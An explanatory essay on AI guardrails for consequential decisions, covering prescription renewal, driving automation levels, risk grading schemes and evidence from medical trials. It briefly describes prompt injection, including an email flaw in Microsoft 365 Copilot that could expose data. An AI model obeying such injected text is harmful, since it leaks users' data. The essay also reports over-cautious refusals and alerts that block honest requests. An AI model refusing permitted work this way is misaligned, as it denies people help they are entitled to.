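# Why guardrails matter as AI systems take on more consequential decisions

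## Consequential decisions, misuse and guardrails explained

A guardrail, in artificial intelligence (AI), is any measure that limits what an AI system does or what its use can lead to. How much guardrails matter depends on what the system is allowed to decide. For example, one medical program reads a patient's record and suggests a drug to a doctor, who decides whether to prescribe it. Another program renews the prescription itself. ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026) describes one such service, Doctronic, which is on trial in Utah. It asks about the patient's medicines and medical history, confirms in a national pharmacy database that a valid prescription exists, and sends the renewal to a local pharmacy. Both programs may run on a large language model, a type of AI model that learns from text, answers in text and can also act once a developer connects it to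 the right tools. Both may make the same mistake, but the second program's mistake goes straight to the pharmacy without a doctor having to approve it first.

A renewal may sound like paperwork. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, a public page about the trial, presents it as routine administrative work that slows clinics down. Some doctors disagree. Alan Smith, a family physician who chairs the state's medical licensing board, often finds after six months that a patient's history or situation has changed, according to Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026). The same essay points out that levothyroxine, a thyroid drug, and sacubitril-valsartan, a heart failure drug, need blood tests for safe use. On that evidence a renewal is a *consequential decision*: one that materially affects someone's life, health, livelihood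 or access to essential services. So is a decision on a loan or a job application, and so is a car's choice to brake or not. (Some laws use the same phrase, with definitions of their own.)

Consequential decisions differ a good deal in their *stakes*, meaning how much harm a wrong decision can do, how many people it can affect and whether anyone can undo it. Stanford Law School's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* reports that Michelle Mello, a health law scholar at Stanford, considers most of the 190 drugs in the Utah trial low risk. So the stakes can vary from patient to patient even when the same program does the same job.

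*Authority* is what an AI system may do without a person approving it first. It varies independently of the stakes. A chatbot that discusses cancer treatment with an oncologist has almost no authority over a very serious matter, while a spam filter has complete authority over a trivial one. It is useful to separate three steps:

- The system *advises*: a person makes the decision and carries it out.
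- The system *acts under review*: it prepares or takes the action, and a person checks it.
- The system *acts alone*: the action takes effect and nobody routinely looks at it.

The middle step is broad because *human review* means that a person checks an AI system's decision either before or after it takes effect. A doctor who checks each renewal before it goes out can stop it, so strictly speaking the system has no authority yet. If the doctor checks a week later, the patient may already have taken the tablets. KLIF's *Can AI Prescribe Medicine?* (2026) reported that Utah has also authorised an AI system to issue first prescriptions for acne, with doctors required to review every case. A system may later move to a different step. Mello warns of "scope creep", in which people accept one use of AI in healthcare and soon find that they have let in much more than they intended.

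### The same steps on the road

*Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), from the engineering standards body SAE, provides a standard vocabulary for driving automation. It defines six levels, from Level 0 (no driving automation) to Level 5 (full driving automation). The important distinction here is between driver assistance and a driverless car.

Driver assistance helps a person who is still driving. At Level 2, the most advanced form, the car keeps itself in its lane and controls its own speed at the same time, and the person must supervise it constantly. A handout from a public education campaign, PAVE's *Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), makes the point bluntly: you are driving even if your feet are off the pedals and you are not steering. A *driverless car* drives itself within set conditions, with no person responsible for taking over. That is Level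 4, and PAVE's example is a local driverless taxi. The set conditions are the car's *operating domain*: the roads, weather and other circumstances in which the driving system may run. (Level 3 falls between the two. The car drives, but a person has to take over when it signals, so it is not driverless in this sense.)

The three steps of authority carry over fairly well to driving. A lane departure warning advises. A Level 2 car acts under review, although the reviewer may have only a second or so to step in. A driverless taxi acts alone. Automatic emergency braking fits less neatly, since it brakes without the driver's approval, but SAE excludes it from driving automation on the grounds that a momentary intervention does not change the driver's role. A system can therefore have real authority over a very narrow part of a task.

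SAE defines the levels by the role the design gives each party, regardless of what the people in the car actually do. A driver who stops watching the road while adaptive cruise control runs is still the driver, and is neglecting the job. *Driving Automation Definitions*, a plain-language guide to the standard, similarly states that you are driving if the design requires you to pay attention. NHTSA, the US road safety agency, tells consumers that even the most automated cars they can buy need a driver's undivided attention. A level therefore establishes who is supposed to be watching but not whether that person is, and much of what people call misuse of AI happens when the person responsible for watching fails to do so.

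### Four things called misuse, and two that are not

In ordinary speech, "misusing AI" covers very different acts, such as a driver dozing off in a Level 2 car and a hacker hijacking a hospital chatbot. A measure that stops the hacker will do nothing about the driver.

*Deliberate misuse* is using or manipulating a system to cause harm or to obtain what it should refuse. A patient who lies to a renewal service to get drugs for resale is one example. A more technical method is *prompt injection*, in which an attacker places text in a model's input, perhaps inside an email or a web page, and the model follows it as an instruction. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes such a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant. A specially written email could expose sensitive data without the user doing anything. Microsoft has since patched the flaw. The survey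 also explains that these attacks can do more harm when a system has more authority. A prompt injection may make a chatbot give a misleading answer, but it can make a system with tools run code, leak data or set off actions that nobody can reverse.

*Over-reliance* is trusting a system more than its performance warrants, so that its errors pass unnoticed. The user means no harm and may be working hard. Automation researchers have long called this "misuse", following Parasuraman and Riley, whose 1997 paper *Humans and Automation* defined the term as overreliance that can lead to monitoring failures or biased decisions. They wrote that people's workload, a machine's reliability and consistency, and how clearly it displays what it is doing all affect how well people monitor it.

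Lee and See, in *Trust in automation* (2004), treat the problem as one of calibration, or how well a person's trust matches what the system can do. In one of their examples, the crew of an Airbus A320 trusted the autopilot and did not take manual control even as it crashed the aircraft. They add that trust can be too coarse as well as too high. A program might be good at renewing prescriptions for blood pressure tablets but poor at spotting a new drug interaction. A doctor who has a single level of trust in it will trust it too little on the renewals, too much on the interactions, or both.

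A third meaning is use outside the intended purpose, such as asking a general writing assistant how much insulin to inject. The person may have a sensible view of how often the assistant errs, but nobody designed or tested it for dosing. Such use is *foreseeable misuse* if the maker could have expected it from ordinary human behaviour. The categories overlap, and the dozing driver is an example of both foreseeable misuse and over-reliance. Calling a use foreseeable shifts part of the burden to the maker, which can plan for tired people who stop paying attention, though it can hardly plan for every strange thing that customers do.

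The last meaning is careless deployment by an organisation. Parasuraman and Riley called this "abuse", a slightly misleading word, since it involves no malice. They meant that designers automate a function, and managers install the result, without due regard for the effect on the people who work with it. Those people are left with whatever tasks the machine doesn't do. Suppose a hospital buys a program that reads scans and, because the program is fast, doubles the number of scans that each radiologist must check. The hospital has made over-reliance on the program almost inevitable, even though no radiologist has decided to be careless. Parasuraman and Riley noted that abuse can promote both this kind of misuse and its opposite.

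The opposite of misuse is *disuse*, the neglect or underuse of automation. Lee and See mention paper mill operators who rejected automated controllers, which undermined the controllers' potential benefits. According to Parasuraman and Riley, a common cause of disuse is false alarms, which often arise because designers ignore how rare the danger is. Suppose that one prescription renewal in 1,000 involves a dangerous drug interaction, and that a warning system catches every such case but also flags 5% of the harmless renewals. In 1,000 renewals it will raise about 51 alarms, of which 50 are false. A busy doctor learns to dismiss the alarms and eventually dismisses a real one. Disuse matters when designing guardrails because it also harms people, such as a patient whose dangerous interaction a good program would have caught, or one who went without medicine because they couldn't get an appointment.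 Guardrails can also cause disuse, because people will stop using a system that refuses or escalates too often.

Systems can also malfunction without anyone misusing them, because the software is wrong or a sensor fails. Malfunction and over-reliance often occur together. Lee and See recount how the automated navigation on a cruise ship, the *Royal Majesty*, malfunctioned and the crew, trusting it too much, did not step in. The ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground.

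A *shared defect* is a fault present in every copy of the same software, so it causes many errors together, which human error mostly does not. A doctor who is mistaken about a drug endangers only their own patients, but the same mistake in a program that renews prescriptions affects every patient whose case triggers it, wherever the program runs, until someone notices.

### Where a guardrail can sit

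It helps to sort guardrails by place, because the place largely determines which of these failures a measure can catch.

Some guardrails are *inside the model*, which developers train to behave in certain ways and refuse certain requests. A medical chatbot that declines to tell a user how much of a drug would be fatal uses this kind of guardrail. In a driverless car the nearest equivalent is crash avoidance, which SAE counts as part of the automated driving system itself from Level 3 upwards. Inside guardrails cost little to run, and every copy of the model includes them. But they share the model's weaknesses. An attacker who persuades the model not to refuse has defeated the guardrail, and a model that misunderstands a case may fail to refuse when it should.

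Other guardrails sit *around the model*, in the surrounding software and in the people who watch it. For systems that act, Qi and colleagues list several: filters on inputs, permission gates on outputs, sealed-off environments for running tools, monitors that look for odd behaviour, and logs that nobody can alter unnoticed. Human review is another. In medicine, the Utah service has a hard stop against unauthorised dispensing of controlled drugs. In driving, the rule is that a Level 4 feature will not operate unless all of its required conditions are met, so a taxi limited to certain streets stays on them. A hard limit on actions works whatever the cause of the trouble. If the system has no means of ordering opioids, it cannot order them, whether an attacker, a confused patient or a bug prompted the attempt. Human review is more flexible, since a person can notice things that no rule anticipated,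 but over-reliance can make it ineffective even when the procedure still appears intact.

The rest are outside the system, in rules and institutions. In medicine, the obvious example is licensing. US state and federal laws limit prescribing to licensed professionals, and Utah had to waive rules before its trial could start. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) lets the state end the arrangement at any time and preserves the legal remedies of anyone the service harms. For cars, the standard example is the recall, which suits shared safety defects because the carmaker has to repair every affected vehicle. Liability, the duty to pay for harm, works more indirectly, by giving makers and hospitals a reason to build the other guardrails well. It is still unclear how strong that reason is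 for medical AI. Mello says the courts have not worked out who is liable, mostly because nobody has yet asked them to decide.

Qi and colleagues observe that safeguards can make a system less useful or more expensive even as they reduce catastrophic failures. Disagreement about guardrails is largely about when this trade-off is worthwhile. One view is that systems should face stricter tests and tighter limits as their decisions become more consequential. Another is that restrictions themselves lead to suffering and death, because they keep capable systems from preventing ordinary human errors. A third is that people should keep making some decisions, however well the machine performs.

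## The case for controls that rise with the stakes

The argument for putting stricter controls on more consequential decisions starts from a simple product:

*expected harm = number of decisions × chance that a decision goes wrong × severity of the result*

Giving an AI system more authority lets it make more decisions, because a person no longer has to approve each one. Its mistakes also become more severe, because they can take effect before anyone reviews them. And it removes the people who used to catch those mistakes. If a doctor who reviews a program's prescription renewals catches half of its harmful errors, removing the doctor doubles the number that reach patients, even though the program hasn't changed.

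When AI systems carry out long tasks, errors can accumulate from step to step and some actions have irreversible effects, as Al-Refai, Shahbaz and colleagues (2026) point out in *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems*. If each of 20 steps has a 1% chance of an uncorrected error, the task goes wrong about 18% of the time.

Caution should grow with the harm a system could do. Frost argues in *AI and harm*, a short blog post, that higher stakes call for more controls, redundancies, guardrails and regulations. Frost also complains that in practice the urge to adopt AI tends to override that caution.

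### Fewer mistakes per decision, more in total

Suppose 1,000 doctors each handle 2,000 prescription renewals a year and make a harmful mistake in one renewal out of 1,000, for a total of 2,000 harmful mistakes. A single AI system makes half as many mistakes per renewal, or one in 2,000. Because it is cheap and available at all hours, patients use it for 10 million renewals a year, and it makes 5,000 harmful mistakes. Each renewal is safer with the system than with a doctor, but total harm is two and a half times as high. Total harm rises whenever the volume grows by a larger factor than the error rate falls.

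That alone is no reason to prefer the doctors. Many of the extra 8 million renewals may go to people who would otherwise have run out of medicine, and the product doesn't count their benefit. The example does show how a guardrail's value grows with scale. Suppose $1 million a year pays for a team that tests the system and halves its mistakes. In a small pilot with 10,000 renewals a year, the team prevents two or three mistakes, at $400,000 each. At 10 million renewals, it prevents 2,500, at $400 each. Skipping the tests would be negligent at full scale, even though they look extravagant for the pilot.

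Human review is different because its cost grows with the number of decisions. If a doctor charges $10 to check each renewal and catches half of the harmful mistakes, preventing one mistake costs $40,000 both in the pilot and at full scale. Higher volume is therefore a reason for better testing and monitoring, while more severe harm is a reason to check cases one by one. "Stricter controls" could mean either, so people who agree on the phrase may still want quite different things.

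### Shared defects and the worst day

The product is an average, and two systems with the same average can have very different worst days. In the example, 5,000 mistakes a year is about 14 a day. If the mistakes were unrelated to each other, as doctors' mistakes mostly are, the worst day of the year might have about 25.

Suppose instead that the system is flawless until a faulty update makes it mishandle one combination of drugs, and that 2% of renewals involve that combination. The system handles about 27,400 renewals a day, so it harms about 550 patients a day after the update. If engineers take nine days to notice and fix the fault, the year's total again comes to roughly 5,000. But hospitals across a country that could cope with 14 extra patients a day may not cope with 550. The system's record before the update also showed no sign of the fault.

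Backup software offers less protection than backup hardware. Schildbach (2018) explains in *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* that hardware tends to fail at random, so a spare part helps, whereas software errors are usually systematic, caused by coding bugs or mistaken requirements. A second copy of the software has the same errors, and even versions written by independent teams are likely to share some.

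Shared defects can be fixed together, because one repair corrects every copy of the system. Waymo's recalls of its driverless taxis worked this way, whereas no single repair could correct the errors of 1,000 doctors. Shared defects are therefore a stronger reason for controls that limit how far a fault spreads before someone notices it than for restricting a widely used system. If the company in the example had sent its update to 1% of patients first, the fault would have harmed five or six people a day during the trial.

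### Attackers choose the case

Deliberate misuse upsets the calculation more seriously, because the failure rate in ordinary use no longer predicts how often the system will fail. Suppose one very odd phrase makes the renewal system approve anything, and an ordinary patient stumbles on it once in 10 million requests. By the usual calculation, this flaw causes one mistake a year and hardly deserves attention. But an attacker who finds the phrase can use it every time, and will use it for whichever drug is most valuable or most dangerous.

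As with prompt injection, what an attacker gains depends on the system's authority. Greater authority also makes the system a more attractive target, so more people will probably look for flaws in it. When assessing the risk of misuse, it is therefore useful to ask how hard a flaw is to exploit and what is the worst thing the system has permission to do. Neither can be inferred from a low error rate in normal use.

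### How car engineers grade hazards

Safety engineers already work to a version of this principle. ISO 26262, the international standard for the safety of electrical and electronic systems in road vehicles, first appeared in 2011 and has a second edition from 2018. Under it, engineers list the ways a system could malfunction and the driving situations in which each malfunction would be dangerous. They then rate each combination on three scales:

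- *Severity* runs from S0 (no injuries) to S3 (life-threatening or fatal injuries).
- *Exposure* is how likely the car is to be in that situation, from E0 (incredible) to E4 (high probability).
- *Controllability* is how well the people involved, usually the driver, could avoid the harm by reacting in time. It runs from C0 (generally controllable) to C3 (difficult or impossible to control).

A table converts the three ratings into an Automotive Safety Integrity Level from A to D, where D has the strictest requirements. As a shortcut, Schildbach adds up the three ratings. A total of 10 means level D, 9 means C, 8 means B and 7 means A. If the total is lower or any rating is zero, ordinary quality management is enough.

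Suppose a lane-centring system stops steering on a fast road, and engineers rate the possible crash S3 and the situation E4. If an attentive driver can normally correct the car, controllability is C2, the total is 9 and the hazard belongs in class C. If nobody is there to take over, controllability is C3, the total is 10 and the class is D. *Functional Safety Assessment of a Generic Automated Lane Centering System* (Brewer, Becker and colleagues, 2018) reproduces the standard's own table, which gives the same two classes. The fault and the road are the same in both cases, so the class rises only because nobody is there to correct the error.

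Schildbach lists a target of 100 random hardware failures per billion hours for class C and 10 for class D, so removing the driver makes the target ten times stricter. *Architecting Safe Automated Driving with Legacy Platforms* (2020) describes how the steering and other existing components that an automated driving system relies on must then meet higher requirements than they were designed for, which raises costs. A faulty assistant in an ordinary car can switch itself off and leave the driver to steer, but a driverless car has to keep working until it reaches a safe stop, so it needs backups for most of its parts.

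A potentially fatal hazard may be placed in class A, or in no class at all, if the situation is rare or the driver can easily cope, as Becker, Yount and colleagues (2018) note in *Functional Safety Assessment of an Automated Lane Centering System*, a study for NHTSA. They rate the disengaged driver of a Level 2 car as a separate case, with worse controllability, and cite research suggesting that such a driver may need around 10 seconds to refocus on the road. At 110 km/h, a car travels about 300 metres in that time.

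Brewer and colleagues found no clear guidance in the standard on whether a driverless car is always C3, and chose that rating as the most cautious. Shinde, Hajieghrary and colleagues (2026), in *Re-imagining ISO 26262 in the Age of Autonomous Vehicles*, object that controllability presupposes an attentive driver and so does not apply directly to a car without one. They propose measuring how reliably the car can hand over to its own fallback system and reach a safe state in time. Engineers would compare the fallback's performance on paper with its performance in real conditions, such as a road with a blocked shoulder. If it fell far enough short, the company would have to change the design or keep the car out of those conditions. Three of the six authors work for Torc Robotics, a subsidiary of Daimler Truck, so they have an interest in the outcome. But the proposed test seems more demanding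 than a fixed C3 rating in one respect, because it requires evidence about each set of conditions.

### How regulators grade medical software

Medicine has a similar scheme. The International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF) is a voluntary group of regulators from around the world. IMDRF's *Software as a Medical Device* (2014) sets out four categories of software that serves a medical purpose without being part of a physical device. Category IV has the highest impact on patients.

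| Patient's situation | Software informs care | Software drives care | Software treats or diagnoses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | II | III | IV |
| Serious | I | II | III |
| Non-serious | I | I | II |

To inform means to supply information that will not trigger immediate action, and to drive means to guide the next test or treatment, for instance by aiding diagnosis. Software that photographs a skin lesion and tracks its growth, to supplement what a clinician already knows, is in category III. Software that analyses the lesion and identifies it as malignant or benign is in category IV. The possible cancer is equally serious in both cases, so the difference in category comes only from the software's role.

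One rule in the document closely resembles controllability. If lay people will use the software in a serious situation without specialist support, the rule treats the situation as critical. A diagnostic program used by specialists in a clinic therefore moves from category III to category IV when patients use it alone on their phones, because no specialist is there to notice a wrong answer.

IMDRF's *Characterization Considerations for Medical Device Software and Software-Specific Risk* (2025) supplements the 2014 matrix without replacing it, and also covers software inside physical devices. Its most relevant addition describes four degrees of autonomy. Software may help a user decide, act under the supervision of someone who can stop it, act alone only in certain cases (such as filtering out normal scans and passing on abnormal ones), or act without any user intervening. The matrix captured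 autonomy only indirectly, since a program that diagnoses might report to a doctor or trigger treatment itself.

Neither document is law. Each country has its own classes for medical devices, although the US regulator, the FDA, presents the four categories on its website.

### A proposal to tier access

Both of these schemes grade a product with a known job. A general-purpose AI model has no single job, and the person who obtains it may decide what it does. In *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, Toh and Jain (2026) therefore propose grading access to systems. Tier 1 would contain deliberately limited systems for learning, which anyone could download and use anonymously. Tier 2 would serve research and development, with registration and identity checks that tighten as capability rises. Tier 3 would limit the most capable systems to vetted organisations, which would use them through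 channels that log their activity and let the provider cut them off.

An evaluator would assess each system's capability, autonomy, operating domain, declared purpose and safety record. The autonomy scale runs from 0, for a system that only answers prompts, to 4, for one that can acquire resources, create other agents or change how it is deployed. At level 3, a system works for long periods with delegated authority over external actions, which alone can push a moderately capable system towards Tier 3.

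A system's tier is the highest it reaches on any of the four counts. ISO 26262 in effect adds its ratings up, so rare exposure can offset a severe outcome. Toh and Jain allow no such offset. Their rule suits deliberate misuse better, because an attacker can seek out the rare case, but it will also place some systems too high. Read literally, it would put a modest scheduling assistant that an airline uses in its operations in the same tier as the most powerful models, because aviation is on the list of high-consequence domains. Medical care seems an odd omission from that list.

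The paper acknowledges that its plan depends on institutions to run it and on a young science of evaluation. It also acknowledges that the plan would concentrate capability in fewer hands, that models leak, and that some developers will publish theirs regardless. It predicts that tiers would make the spread of dangerous systems slower and more expensive, but does not claim they would end it.

### Unknown probabilities

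A weakness in the argument is that nobody knows a new system's chance of failure well, and testing alone will rarely establish it. To show with 95% confidence that a system fails fewer than 10 times in a billion hours, engineers would need about 300 million hours without a failure, equivalent to 1,000 cars driving day and night for 34 years. Schildbach also thinks that brute-force statistics won't work, and adds that, strictly speaking, nobody could change the system during the test.

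The best reply is that the grading schemes work without this number. None of the three ratings in ISO 26262 measures how likely a part is to fail (exposure is the likelihood of the driving situation). The class determines how rarely the part *may* fail, and engineers have to meet that target. Similarly, IMDRF found no broad consensus in its 2025 document on how to estimate the probability of software failure, and suggests setting it to 1 and working from the other factors. It also recommends assigning a category before counting the benefit of any safeguards. It notes that security specialists often look at how exploitable a weakness is instead of how probable harm is.

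This reply seems right up to a point, but if regulators assume that all software fails, they will put a program that is wrong once in 100 cases in the same category as one that is wrong once in a million. Treating them alike is sensible when deciding how much evidence to require for a new system, but not when a system already has that evidence.

### Gaming the classes

Another objection is that companies will describe their products in ways that earn them a lower risk class. Synopsys' *What is ASIL*, a software vendor's guide to the car classes, notes that the definitions rely on words like "usually" and "likely", and asks whether "usually" avoiding injury means 60% of the time or 90%. The medical matrix is even easier to exploit, because the category depends on the maker's own statement of what the software is for. A company can get category III instead of IV by calling its program an aid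 to diagnosis rather than saying it diagnoses, even if busy doctors accept all its results. Companies have a similar incentive to seek a lower risk class under the EU's AI Act.

Several measures can make risk classifications harder to game. SAE's *Considerations for ISO 26262 ASIL Hazard Classification* (2023) provides a method and worked results for grading vehicle motion systems, which leaves less to each company's judgement. Toh and Jain would let a declared purpose raise a system's tier but never lower it below what its capability or autonomy indicates, and they would have independent bodies certify the result. Some gaming would still be possible, because someone has to judge how autonomous a system is when a doctor clicks "approve" 300 times a day.

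In *Regulating the Risks of AI*, law professor Kaminski argues that risk regulation can disguise policy decisions as technical ones. How many injuries are acceptable, and whose, is a political question even when the answer is given as a letter from A to D. Kaminski adds that this style of regulation works best on harms that are easy to count, and that it usually assumes a technology will be used and tries to fix it, when sometimes it may be better not to use it at all. The expected-harm calculation can rank hazards, but it can't resolve these concerns or determine which harms to include.

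### When a safer system deserves fewer controls

An AI system that makes a tenth as many mistakes as a doctor can still warrant more controls than the doctor, partly because those controls may be the reason it makes so few mistakes. A low average error rate is also a poor guide to what the next faulty update or an attacker might do. Neither point justifies keeping every control forever, and the schemes themselves allow some relaxation. In exceptional cases, ISO 26262 lets engineers skip its development process for a component with a good enough record in use, and the record must be better where more is at stake. By Schildbach's account, the observed rate of incidents must be below 1,000 per billion hours for class A and below 1 for class D. Toh and Jain similarly give a system with demonstrated safety the broadest access that its tier permits.

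The harder part of the objection concerns people who would be worse off without the system. The car ratings and the medical matrix both grade the harm that a product might cause, but not the harm it might prevent. IMDRF says that any regulatory assessment should also weigh the benefit to health. A control that stops 100 bad renewals but leaves 10,000 people without their medicine could easily do more harm than it prevents.

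## The case that restricting AI costs lives

Critics of heavy restriction argue that regulators tend to overlook the harm a system would have prevented. Regulators have to face the victims of a dangerous product they approved, but they rarely hear from the people a useful product they held back would have saved, because nobody can tell those people apart from other casualties of human error. Michigan Public (2026) reported on Njeri, a Kenyan clinician who credits an AI tool with helping her spot a child's heart defect. "That child would have just gone home," she said. If her clinic had never had the tool, nobody would have blamed its absence for the missed diagnosis.

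On this view, AI should be compared with whoever makes the decision now, not with perfection. Skeptic's *Driverless Cars and Human Error* says of driving: "The human driver is the control group." American drivers have a poor record. The article cites official figures of 39,254 road deaths in 2024 and an estimated 36,640 in 2025. RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) recounts that Mark Rosekind, then the head of NHTSA, made the same argument in 2016. He expected the wait for perfect cars to be very long and asked how many people would die during it.

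Delaying driverless cars may cause more deaths than it first appears. *The utilitarian math overwhelming says we should be aggressive in robocar development*, a blog post, assumes that if the cars arrive a year later, they also reach full use roughly a year later. The delay then in effect removes a year of full use, rather than a first year in which a few cars would have saved a few people. If the cars eventually do 80% of US driving and cause a fifth as many deaths per mile as human drivers, a one-year delay would eventually lead to about 23,000 more deaths, based on the 2025 level of road deaths. The argument's weak point is its assumption that adoption would not catch up after a late start.

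### RAND's model of waiting

Nidhi Kalra and David Groves, of the policy research organisation RAND, worked out this argument in more detail in *The Enemy of Good* (2017). They compared letting the public use highly automated cars once the cars were 10% safer than the average human driver with waiting until they were 75% or 90% safer.

Kalra and Groves (2017) set out the workings in *RAND Model of Automated Vehicle Safety (MAVS)*. A user of the model chooses how fast driving would grow without the new cars, whether ordinary cars become safer, how quickly people adopt the new ones, whether these make people drive more, how safe they are at first and later, and whether owners can upgrade them. The model then estimates deaths in each year with and without the cars. If the amount of driving stays the same, the core of the calculation is roughly this:

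*lives saved in a year = deaths without the cars × their share of driving × how much safer they are*

If 40,000 people die on the roads each year, driverless cars that do 5% of the driving and are 10% safer than human drivers save 200 lives a year. Cars that do 80% of the driving and are 90% safer save 28,800. Nearly all the benefit therefore comes late, and the total depends mostly on how soon the cars become both common and much safer than human drivers, and much less on how safe they are at release. Kalra even suggested in RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016) that releasing cars slightly worse than human drivers might save more lives overall, if early use made them improve faster.

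RAND published two of its scenarios in full:

| | Early release | Late release |
|---|---|---|
| Cars go on sale | 2020 | 2040 |
| Safety at release | 10% safer than human drivers | Nearly perfect |
| About 90% safer | By 2035 | From the start |
| 80% of US driving | After 40 years | After 30 years |
| Lives saved by 2070 | 1.1 million | 580,000 |

The late cars catch up somewhat because buyers trust them and adopt them a decade faster, but they still save 520,000 fewer lives. Most of that gap seems to come from how slowly people replace their cars, since the early cars become nearly perfect only five years before the late ones appear.

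Kalra and Groves ran 500 scenarios for the release of self-driving cars. Early release saved more lives in the short term in most scenarios, and in the long term in all of them. At best, waiting saved roughly as many lives, and only if the cars improved quickly without wide use. Kalra and Groves thought this implausible, because the cars learn largely from experience on the road. Groves told Medical Xpress in 2017 that near-perfect cars might be extremely hard to achieve without widespread deployment.

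These are scenarios and not forecasts. Nobody could buy such a car in 2020, and the model does not predict how fast the technology will spread or improve. It also compares only two ways of learning. Companies have since gained experience with small fleets of taxis on limited streets, which is neither general release nor waiting, and Waymo's crash figures now provide more direct evidence than any scenario could. If small fleets can supply most of the learning, the condition that Kalra and Groves dismissed becomes more plausible and a delay in general release costs less. (RAND discloses that Kalra's spouse was president of Nuro, a robotics start-up, and states that this had no influence on the work.)

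It would also be hard to know whether a car had reached the 10% mark. Kalra calculated in 2016 that a car would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that it was at least as safe as human drivers. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night would take more than 12 years to cover that distance, while 10,000 cars would take six weeks. By a rough calculation, showing a 10% advantage would take about 24 billion miles, or about 11 years for the larger fleet. Over that distance, the cars would cause some 220 deaths, compared with 240 for human drivers. In practice, regulators would have to rely on more frequent events, such as injuries, and on other evidence. Supporters of early release see this as another reason to deploy, since only wide use can show how safe the cars are. But it also means that a car released because it seemed slightly safer than human drivers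 may turn out to be slightly more dangerous.

### Evidence from breast screening and Kenyan clinics

Medicine offers something the RAND model could not, which is randomised comparisons with the people who now decide.

In standard Swedish breast screening, two radiologists read each mammogram. The MASAI trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to that procedure or to AI-supported screening. According to Lund University, the software used a risk score to send each mammogram to one or two radiologists and marked suspicious findings for them. The latest results appear in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading*, by Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson (2026). An interval cancer is one that screening missed and doctors diagnosed before the next round, or within two years of a woman's last scheduled screening.

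HealthDay (2026) reports 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. The difference, which ecancer presents as a 12% reduction, is about 82 cancers against 93, and chance alone would produce a gap that large about four times in ten. The evidence is firmer that the AI procedure was *non-inferior*, meaning it was not worse by more than a margin the researchers had fixed beforehand. It also caught a significantly larger share of cancers than the 73.8% caught in the comparison group. According to epocrates, a medical reference service, specificity was 98.5% in both groups, so healthy women were no more likely to get a false alarm with AI.

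The second radiologist is a guardrail, and the trial removed it for many women without a measurable loss. In press comments quoted by AJMC, Gommers suggested that easing radiologists' workload might shorten waiting times. But at least one radiologist still read every mammogram and made the decision, and the software determined only whether a second would read it too.

The other study, *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025), covered 39,849 visits at 15 clinics in Penda Health's Nairobi network. Penda randomly gave about half of its clinicians AI Consult, a tool that used OpenAI's GPT-4o to check their notes during the visit. The tool showed green for no concern, yellow for optional advice, and red for a serious problem that the clinician had to read about and acknowledge before continuing. Physicians who did not know which visits had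 involved AI rated a random sample of 5,666 visits. Clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors.

In absolute terms, the tool prevented one diagnostic error for every 18 visits and one treatment error for every 14. Those figures imply that clinicians without it made a diagnostic error in about a third of visits and a treatment error in more than half. The raters saw only the written records, so some of these apparent errors may have been failures to write things down. Even so, the figures support the claim that the people who now make these decisions can be much less reliable than the ideal critics compare AI to.

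It is less clear that patients got better. In follow-up calls, 3.8% of patients in the AI group said they were not feeling better, against 4.3% in the other group, a difference that could easily be chance. OpenAI paid for the study and took part in the analysis. A later randomised trial at Penda, with funding from the Gates Foundation, measured outcomes directly. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues followed 9,691 patients for 14 days. Treatment failed for 2.2% of the AI group and 2.0% of the others. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the estimate favoured the tool, but the plausible range still ran from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to one more. Bilal Mateen, a senior author, called the findings "reassuring but also sobering" in the University of Birmingham's announcement. According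 to the announcement, detecting a modest effect on deaths or hospital stays might take more than 100,000 patients.

Clinicians made the final decision in both Penda studies, which protected patients from some bad advice. When experts reviewed 1,000 red alerts in the later trial, they judged 42 to be at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate, and an autonomous system would have acted on those. But patients also missed out on some good advice. The experts rated 918 of the alerts as safe and appropriate, yet clinicians fully followed only 195, and the experts thought the clinician's response was unjustified in 716 cases. The trial does not show whether a system acting alone would have done better or worse.

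### How guardrails do harm

Penda's tool was itself a guardrail for human clinicians, and the company's difficulties with it show how a safety measure can fail by being too cautious. In early tests it raised red alerts whenever a patient's history was incomplete. The missing details were reasonable to ask about, but collecting them all would have drastically changed how the clinics worked. Penda accepted a looser threshold because clinicians who see too many alerts may begin to ignore them. A worse problem was a bug that triggered a new check of whatever the clinician was still typing each time they acknowledged an alert, which could produce another alert and repeat the cycle.

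Penda first considered running the check only when a patient left for the pharmacy or laboratory. By then the clinician had often explained the plan to the patient and found it awkward to take back, so a check that late would take time and prevent little. The company moved the check earlier and chose a faster model over more capable but slower ones.

Requiring a doctor to approve each case can add days of delay. A week-long review comes too late for a patient with two tablets left, so it matters that Utah's prescription renewal service escalated some cases out of excess caution. Concern about such harm is also one reason regulators have loosened rules, as the FDA did in 2026 for some medical software.

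Needless refusals are harder to measure, because people turned away by a chatbot usually leave no trace beyond an unanswered question, but there can be many of them. Suppose one request in 10,000 is malicious, and a filter blocks 90% of those but also 2% of honest requests. In 10 million requests, it blocks 900 malicious requests and about 200,000 honest ones, or 222 honest requests for each malicious one. At that same accuracy, the filter may be worth using if the attackers want help with a biological weapon. It is not worth using if the honest users are parents asking how much paracetamol a feverish child can safely take, and the same facts are printed on the packet.

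### Avoidable failures and early disasters

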